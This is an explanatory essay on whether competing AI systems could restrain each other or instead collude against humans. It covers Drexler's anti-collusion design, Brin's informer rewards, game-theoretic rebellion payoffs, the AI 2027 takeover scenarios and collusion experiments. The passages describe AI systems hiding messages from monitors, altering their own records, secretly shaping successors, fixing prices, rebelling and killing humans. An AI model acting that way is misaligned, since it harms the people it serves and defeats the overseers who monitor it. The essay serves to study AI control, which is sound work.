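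The contest between the United States and China over chips already affects other countries. The American rule of 16 November, which aims to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad, requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A Malaysian company therefore needs an American licence to get advanced chips for its own data centre, while an American company building one in Malaysia may not need a licence.

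Hardware vetoes could extend this dependence to every country that buys the chips. If Washington and Beijing held the only keys, they could agree to switch off the ministry's computers in Nairobi, or to forbid anyone else to train a model as strong as theirs. Giving other countries a share in the keys and a vote on the rules would make such collusion harder. But the more parties that must agree to a shutdown, the less useful the veto is to a state that thinks its rival is weeks from superintelligence. An agreement could instead let any party stop a dangerous project while requiring broad consent to change the rules, but then the most nervous or greedy government would again decide for all the others.

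## AI systems with different values as checks on one another

Companies and states can use AI to restrain each other only while they control it. If AI systems began pursuing their own aims, one of them could become the dominant actor, and perhaps only another AI system would be strong enough to restrain it. Some researchers hope that several powerful systems from different developers, with different goals, would block one another's attempts to take over and expose one another's lies. Others expect such systems to make a deal with each other that excludes humans.

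### Why several systems might be safer than one

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of an online book about cooperation, takes as its model the American constitution, which Madison defended. If each AI system is a small player among many, it benefits from rules that let it trade with the others, so it has a reason to help stop any system that tries to overthrow those rules. OpenAI's founders had much the same hope early on. An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to build a system with perfect values.

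The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. In a thought experiment, they suppose that each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth will take humanity's side, and humans may also find allies among the rest, as small states do.

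Like the moral diversity model, this argument relies on a large group including some members with good values. If each of ten systems independently has a 10 per cent chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. But developers train their models on much the same text with similar methods, so a single flaw could affect all ten. One friendly system might also be too weak to protect anyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that humans could become civilian casualties in a long war between AI systems. They tentatively judge that several systems would be safer, but this depends on such wars being rare.

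### Whether a second system would be ready in time

A second system can restrain the first only if it survives long enough to defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with three lengths of time. *A* is how long the first system needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rivals, *L* is how far the second system lags behind it, and *D* is how long the second system needs to prepare a defence. The first system ends up alone if

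*A* < *L* + *D*

For example, suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, and the second system appears 15 days after the first and needs 3 days to defend itself. Its defence is ready on day 18, and both systems survive. If the attack takes only 6 days to prepare and the second system appears 60 days after the first, the first can attack before the second exists. In the model, both systems take equally long to develop, so the length of that period does not affect the result.

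The defender starts late, which gives the attacker an advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a single winner may well be the more likely outcome, though they also consider it the more dangerous one. In cyberwarfare, an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. But a defender with enough resources might find nearly all the flaws, so heavy investment in security could reverse the advantage. A shorter lag would also help the defender, but it requires a close race between developers, which leaves each of them less time for safety.

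### Drexler's conditions against collusion

Even if several systems survive, they might cooperate against humans. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has the most detailed plan for preventing this. He says the computer scientist Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990. He presented it in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

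Drexler thinks it is a mistake to imagine future AI as a united "them" facing "us". He would divide a large task among many systems. Some would compete to propose plans, while others looked for flaws in them. Humans would choose a plan with advice from competing AI systems, specialised agents would carry out the steps, and further systems would monitor the results and report to people. The arrangement could perform at a superintelligent level without containing a superintelligent agent.

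He then asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for entirely selfish systems. The table pairs conditions that help collusion with those that hinder it, and gives the design choice that produces each obstacle.

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Ask several systems for competing answers |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector ruins it | Use many critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
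| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Give proposers and critics conflicting objectives |
| Free communication | Few channels for messages | Connect systems only where the task requires it |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can hardly observe | Use fixed models that do not remember earlier problems |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Tell each system only what its task requires |

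Suppose a government asks twenty AI systems to look for hidden dangers in the design of a new AI, and the systems would prefer the dangers to stay hidden. Any one of them can raise the alarm, so the dangers stay hidden only if all twenty keep quiet. If each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. With two systems it would be 81 per cent. If the systems are copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance is 90 per cent however many there are. This is why Drexler wants systems with different histories and aims.

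Conspirators often rely on future rewards and punishments, but a system that cannot remember earlier problems cannot return a favour or take revenge on an informer. Limits on communication also make it harder for the systems to agree on a false story.

Drexler claims that good engineering already favours most of these choices, since people who want reliable answers will consult several independent systems. This is plausible for a safety laboratory but less so for the market as a whole. Customers want assistants that remember them, and companies want agents that can work together for days. Both features remove obstacles to collusion.

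His argument is also narrower than the general hope for a balance among AI systems, because it concerns systems that someone has deliberately arranged, with limits on what each can know and whom it can contact. Two superintelligences that run the armies of rival countries would meet most of the conditions in the left-hand column, since they would be few, have long memories and deal with each other constantly.

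In his 2025 comments, Drexler still calls progress in making individual systems trustworthy extraordinarily important. But he thinks it is wrong to restrict AI development on the grounds that nobody can use advanced AI safely without a breakthrough in that field. He would use untrusted systems to plan defences, for example by having some invent attacks in simulated war games while others look for ways to stop the attacks.

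### Brin's rewards for informers

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, has made a case for rivalry among AI systems aimed more at general readers. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that only competition among the powerful has ever restrained them, as when lawyers oppose each other in court. Like Cotra, he expects people to need AI systems to catch other AI systems that cheat.

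Brin would reward an AI system with extra memory, processing power or physical resources for reporting another system's misconduct. People would need to tell the systems apart, so each would have a registered name and keep what he calls a "Soul Kernel" in one particular piece of hardware. The system could do most of its work elsewhere, but customers and other AIs could check the kernel to confirm its identity, and could refuse to do business with any system without a kernel. This refusal could spread faster than legislation. Brin also wants the systems to be roughly equal in strength.

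Brin admits he does not know whether the plan would work. In January 2026 he still hoped for competition among AIs, with "just barely enough overmind to supervise and regulate" (Brin, 2026).

Brin and Drexler both favour rivalry among AI systems, but Brin would give AIs permanent identities and reputations, while Drexler would have many of them forget each problem before starting the next. A permanent identity makes it possible to punish an AI for cheating humans, but it could also help AIs conspire by letting them learn which others keep secrets and honour bargains.

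An objection to any such reward appears in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The piece compares humans to a few children who nominally govern a city of warring sociopaths. The children keep a chest of treasure and pay anyone who informs on a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

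The supplement adds that the temptation would be strongest when humans were using AI systems to build a superintelligence that served human interests. Once it existed, the untrustworthy systems would have lost their last chance at power, so they would have a strong reason to cooperate before then.

### A bargain that leaves humans out

Systems with opposed values may still prefer a deal with each other to serving humans. Suppose there are two systems, and each cares only about the resources it gets for its own purposes. Humans control resources worth 100 and give each loyal system 10. If both systems rebel, they have an 80 per cent chance of winning and taking 50 each, and otherwise get nothing, so rebellion is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 to each. A loyal system approached by a rebel reports the plot and receives a bonus of 20 on top of its usual 10, while the rebel gets nothing.

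The table shows A's result first, then B's.

| | B rebels | B stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| A rebels | 40, 40 | 0, 30 |
| A stays loyal | 30, 0 | 10, 10 |

Each system does best by matching the other's choice to rebel or stay loyal. If A thinks B will rebel with probability *q*, rebellion is worth 40*q* to A and loyalty is worth 30*q* + 10(1 − *q*), so A rebels when *q* is above one half. This holds even if A and B dislike each other or want different things.

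Raising the bonus from 20 to 35 breaks the deal, because reporting a rebel is then worth 45 and each system does better by staying loyal whatever the other does. The treasure-chest objection applies if the systems become so strong that a joint rebellion succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. Rebelling together is then worth more than 45, and the bonus of 35 no longer deters them.

The bonus also stops mattering if A and B can make a binding agreement, because neither can then betray the other to collect it. They compare 40 from rebellion with 10 from loyalty. If loyalty still earns 10, humans could deter them only by keeping the chance of a successful rebellion below 20 per cent, since 0.2 × 50 = 10. Strong defences against both systems would therefore be more dependable than paying one to inform on the other.

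The deal also fails if the systems' aims are exact opposites, so that any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. If both rebel, A expects 0.8 × (50 − 50) = 0. Reporting B gives A 30, and no contract between them can improve on that, because it could not help one without hurting the other.

Yudkowsky has replied that nobody knows how to use present training methods to give two AI systems exactly opposite aims. Systems whose aims merely differ can still gain from cooperation. One system might detest a universe controlled by the other, yet still prefer an even chance of controlling it to letting humans switch them both off. Defenders of rivalry answer that resources are finite, so such an alliance would last only until one side could betray the other. They may be right, but a temporary alliance could still last long enough to remove humans from power. The alliance against Hitler broke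 up soon after victory, but by then it had destroyed his regime.

### Whether AI systems could trust each other

In the example, the outcome depends on whether A and B can trust each other. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested a way they might do so in *trade or merge?* (2008). Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trade involves haggling and the cost of enforcing contracts, and each side may miss opportunities because the other hides information. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the merged company has to manage employees and executives with interests of their own. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than companies, because two AIs could create a third that pursued the goals of both.

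Suppose system A values one planet at 10 and another at 2, while system B has the opposite preferences. If they split each planet in half, each gets 5 + 1 = 6. A merged system that gave equal weight to both sets of goals would use each planet for the goals it served better, so each side would get 10. The systems gain by cooperating here because their values differ, so diversity can increase the gains from collusion, even though it may also make collusion harder to organise, as Drexler says.

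In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai described the consequences for humans. He was responding partly to the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared humans in a robot economy to retired people choosing a country to live in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mostly want neighbours who respect property. Hanson argued that humans could live comfortably on their savings if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans. Dai objected that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

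He also thought that a safe AI, one that lets humans shut it down or change it, could hardly merge with one that does not, because the other system would not want humans to have that power over the merged system. If merging brings large advantages, the controllable systems will be at a disadvantage.

Before AI systems merge, each must verify that the merged system will pursue the agreed goals. Nobody can currently read a neural network's goals reliably, and systems no better at this than humans would have trouble trusting a merger. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that superintelligences would solve this problem for themselves. Humans could not be parties to the agreement because they would be unable to check its terms.

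The essay also describes how AI systems might cooperate without exchanging messages. Better reasoners should make fewer idiosyncratic mistakes, so superintelligences would reason in similar ways. Each could then predict the others by examining its own thinking. If one concluded that rebellion was best, it would expect the others to conclude the same, and all of them could act on that conclusion. Humans could not follow this reasoning or take part in it.

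This seems the least certain route to collusion. Two excellent reasoners might agree that they should cooperate and still disagree about how to divide the gains, since good reasoning alone doesn't choose between a 50–50 split and a 70–30 one. They may also have different information about their situations, especially if their designers arranged it. Drexler has argued that critics would need something close to a theorem to dismiss his approach, and general remarks about the systems' cleverness fall short of that.

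Yudkowsky's main challenge to Drexler is to ask what the systems would be used for, because even if people can keep moderately capable systems from colluding, someone else may build much stronger ones six months later. Drexler replies that the earlier systems could help build defences in the meantime, with far more resources than a later attacker could obtain. His plan therefore needs collusion to stay difficult only until those defences are in place. The plan is more plausible if the systems' ability to coordinate improves gradually and people use the time to prepare.

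### The analogy with European empires

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, has compared humans to the peoples whom European empires colonised. European states fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of the world among themselves more or less peacefully. In his example, a member of a Native American tribe who expected treaties and the European balance of power to keep the tribe safe would have been disastrously wrong. Kokotajlo expected something similar if people built several AIs with different designs and owners and told them to compete. The AIs might even fight each other and still leave humans out of any deal they reached.

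At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African government took part. Their rivalry did little to protect Africans, and may have made matters worse by encouraging each empire to claim land before the others could.

The LessWrong essay attributes such deals to how often the parties talk. It imagines a local leader who tries to play two colonial powers against each other by offering to help one trap the other. The powers hate each other more than they dislike him, but they share a diplomatic culture and meet each other far more often than they meet him. Between his meetings with one side, the two powers discuss other business, drop hints about his offer and make each other better offers. Eventually they agree to cheat him. Two AI systems that could negotiate thousands of times while a human read one message would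 have an even greater advantage.

Colonial history also has exceptions. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence between British and French territory, partly because each empire preferred a buffer to a shared border, but it had to give up large territories to both. Ethiopia acquired European weapons and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Rivalry between empires helped countries that had a government, an army or a location that the empires had to take into account. Humans would likewise need something that AI systems could not easily take or do without, such as control of power stations and chip factories. Humans are likely to have more of this leverage before they automate most of their industry than afterward.

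A more hopeful commenter on the LessWrong essay expects systems that partly share human values to form a coalition around humanity, much as the democracies allied with one another in the Second World War. He expects the other systems to form a weaker coalition of convenience. But the democracies won that war together with Stalin, and Poles suffered much of the resulting harm. A coalition of mostly friendly AIs might also need a dangerous partner and let it have what it wanted.

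### The bargains in AI 2027 and its sequel

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, describes how such a bargain might come about. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses older AI models to monitor newer ones. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's, and then helps monitor it. The older monitors are too weak to understand what is happening. In the version where the company keeps racing China, the leading systems in both countries have aims that their governments do not know about.

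In 2029 both countries have large arsenals of AI-designed weapons, and their AI systems help them negotiate a peace. The two countries agree to replace these systems with a shared successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both nations, but the two systems have built it around a compromise between their own aims. In 2030 Consensus-1 uses biological weapons to kill almost everyone. The governments thought their rivalry would make each country's AI a check on the other's, but the negotiations gave the two systems a chance to combine.

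The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) considers a closer race, in which the two strongest American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. The government orders Agent-4 and a rival company's system, Elara-3, to test each other, much as Brin and Drexler might recommend, and isolates the copies that do the testing so that they cannot collude. Elara-3 is trustworthy and concludes that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. The human experts cannot tell for certain which system is right, but the president shuts Agent-4 down anyway.

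By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The Chinese system, Deep-1, has different aims, but the two join forces because neither can resist the United States alone. They mix their copies throughout the Chinese company so that each depends on the other. Later they threaten war and offer Elara-3 a settlement. Deep-1, now upgraded to Deep-2, gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the remaining quarter and the Earth on behalf of the United States and its allies. A new Consensus-1 enforces the agreement. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, while the other two conceal the division of space from the governments that host them. Deep-2 and Agent-4 eventually let the Chinese government fall.

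Humanity survives in this version because one of the three negotiators works for it. This gives some support to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's view that a friendly minority can protect humans. It also shows that this protection might require large concessions. The unfriendly systems are weaker than the United States and Elara-3, but they get three quarters of space because they are willing to risk a catastrophic war and Elara-3 is not.

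The scenarios show that such bargains are conceivable, but they give little evidence of how likely they are. The 2026 scenario's author says he took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after other endings did not work, so the two stories are not independent. Kokotajlo found the sequel's pace a bit too fast and its ending a bit too optimistic. The sequel also shows how difficult a deal between rival AIs could be. Until the new chips are ready, the parties have to shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and watch each other closely, and they could fail at any stage.

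### Experiments with AI systems that compete

Researchers have begun to test whether AI models collude in markets at customers' expense. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran an early test in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024. Two pricing agents based on GPT-4 sold competing products in a simulated market for 300 rounds. They could see past prices but could not send each other messages, and nobody told them to collude. They still settled on prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid starting a price war. Small changes in the wording of their instructions changed the prices substantially. Both agents used the same model and played many rounds, two of the conditions that Drexler would avoid.

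*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) studied simulated markets in which AI sellers and buyers post offers. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other, as Drexler's list would predict. Their tendency to collude also varied by model and changed when they were under oversight or when an authority figure pressed them for results.

Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros compared models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). The models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other and against simple fixed strategies, in seven tournaments with nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed them. OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores, and Anthropic's were the quickest to forgive.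 These differences give some hope that models from different developers would not all join the same conspiracy. But a ruthless model and a forgiving one can still cooperate when both benefit, and this game included no humans whom they could cheat together.

In a February 2026 test, the company Andon Labs had several AI models run competing vending machines in a simulation and told them to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors to fix prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, but it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and kept its own cheap ones secret. Like the European empires, it cooperated with its rivals at other people's expense while still trying to beat them.

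Models may also be able to coordinate without their overseers noticing. Foresight Institute describes a study by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI giving investment advice had bad news about Microsoft that it was not allowed to reveal. It was allowed to discuss the weather, and it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI changed its investment decision in response to the hint. Limits on communication would therefore have to address hidden messages as well as who may communicate.

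In all these experiments, models pursued goals given in their instructions, usually profit, in games with small stakes. None tested whether systems with conflicting aims of their own would cooperate against humans. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents coordinated a real cyberattack that nobody had authorised, but they all came from one developer, so the incident is better evidence about similar systems than about rivals.
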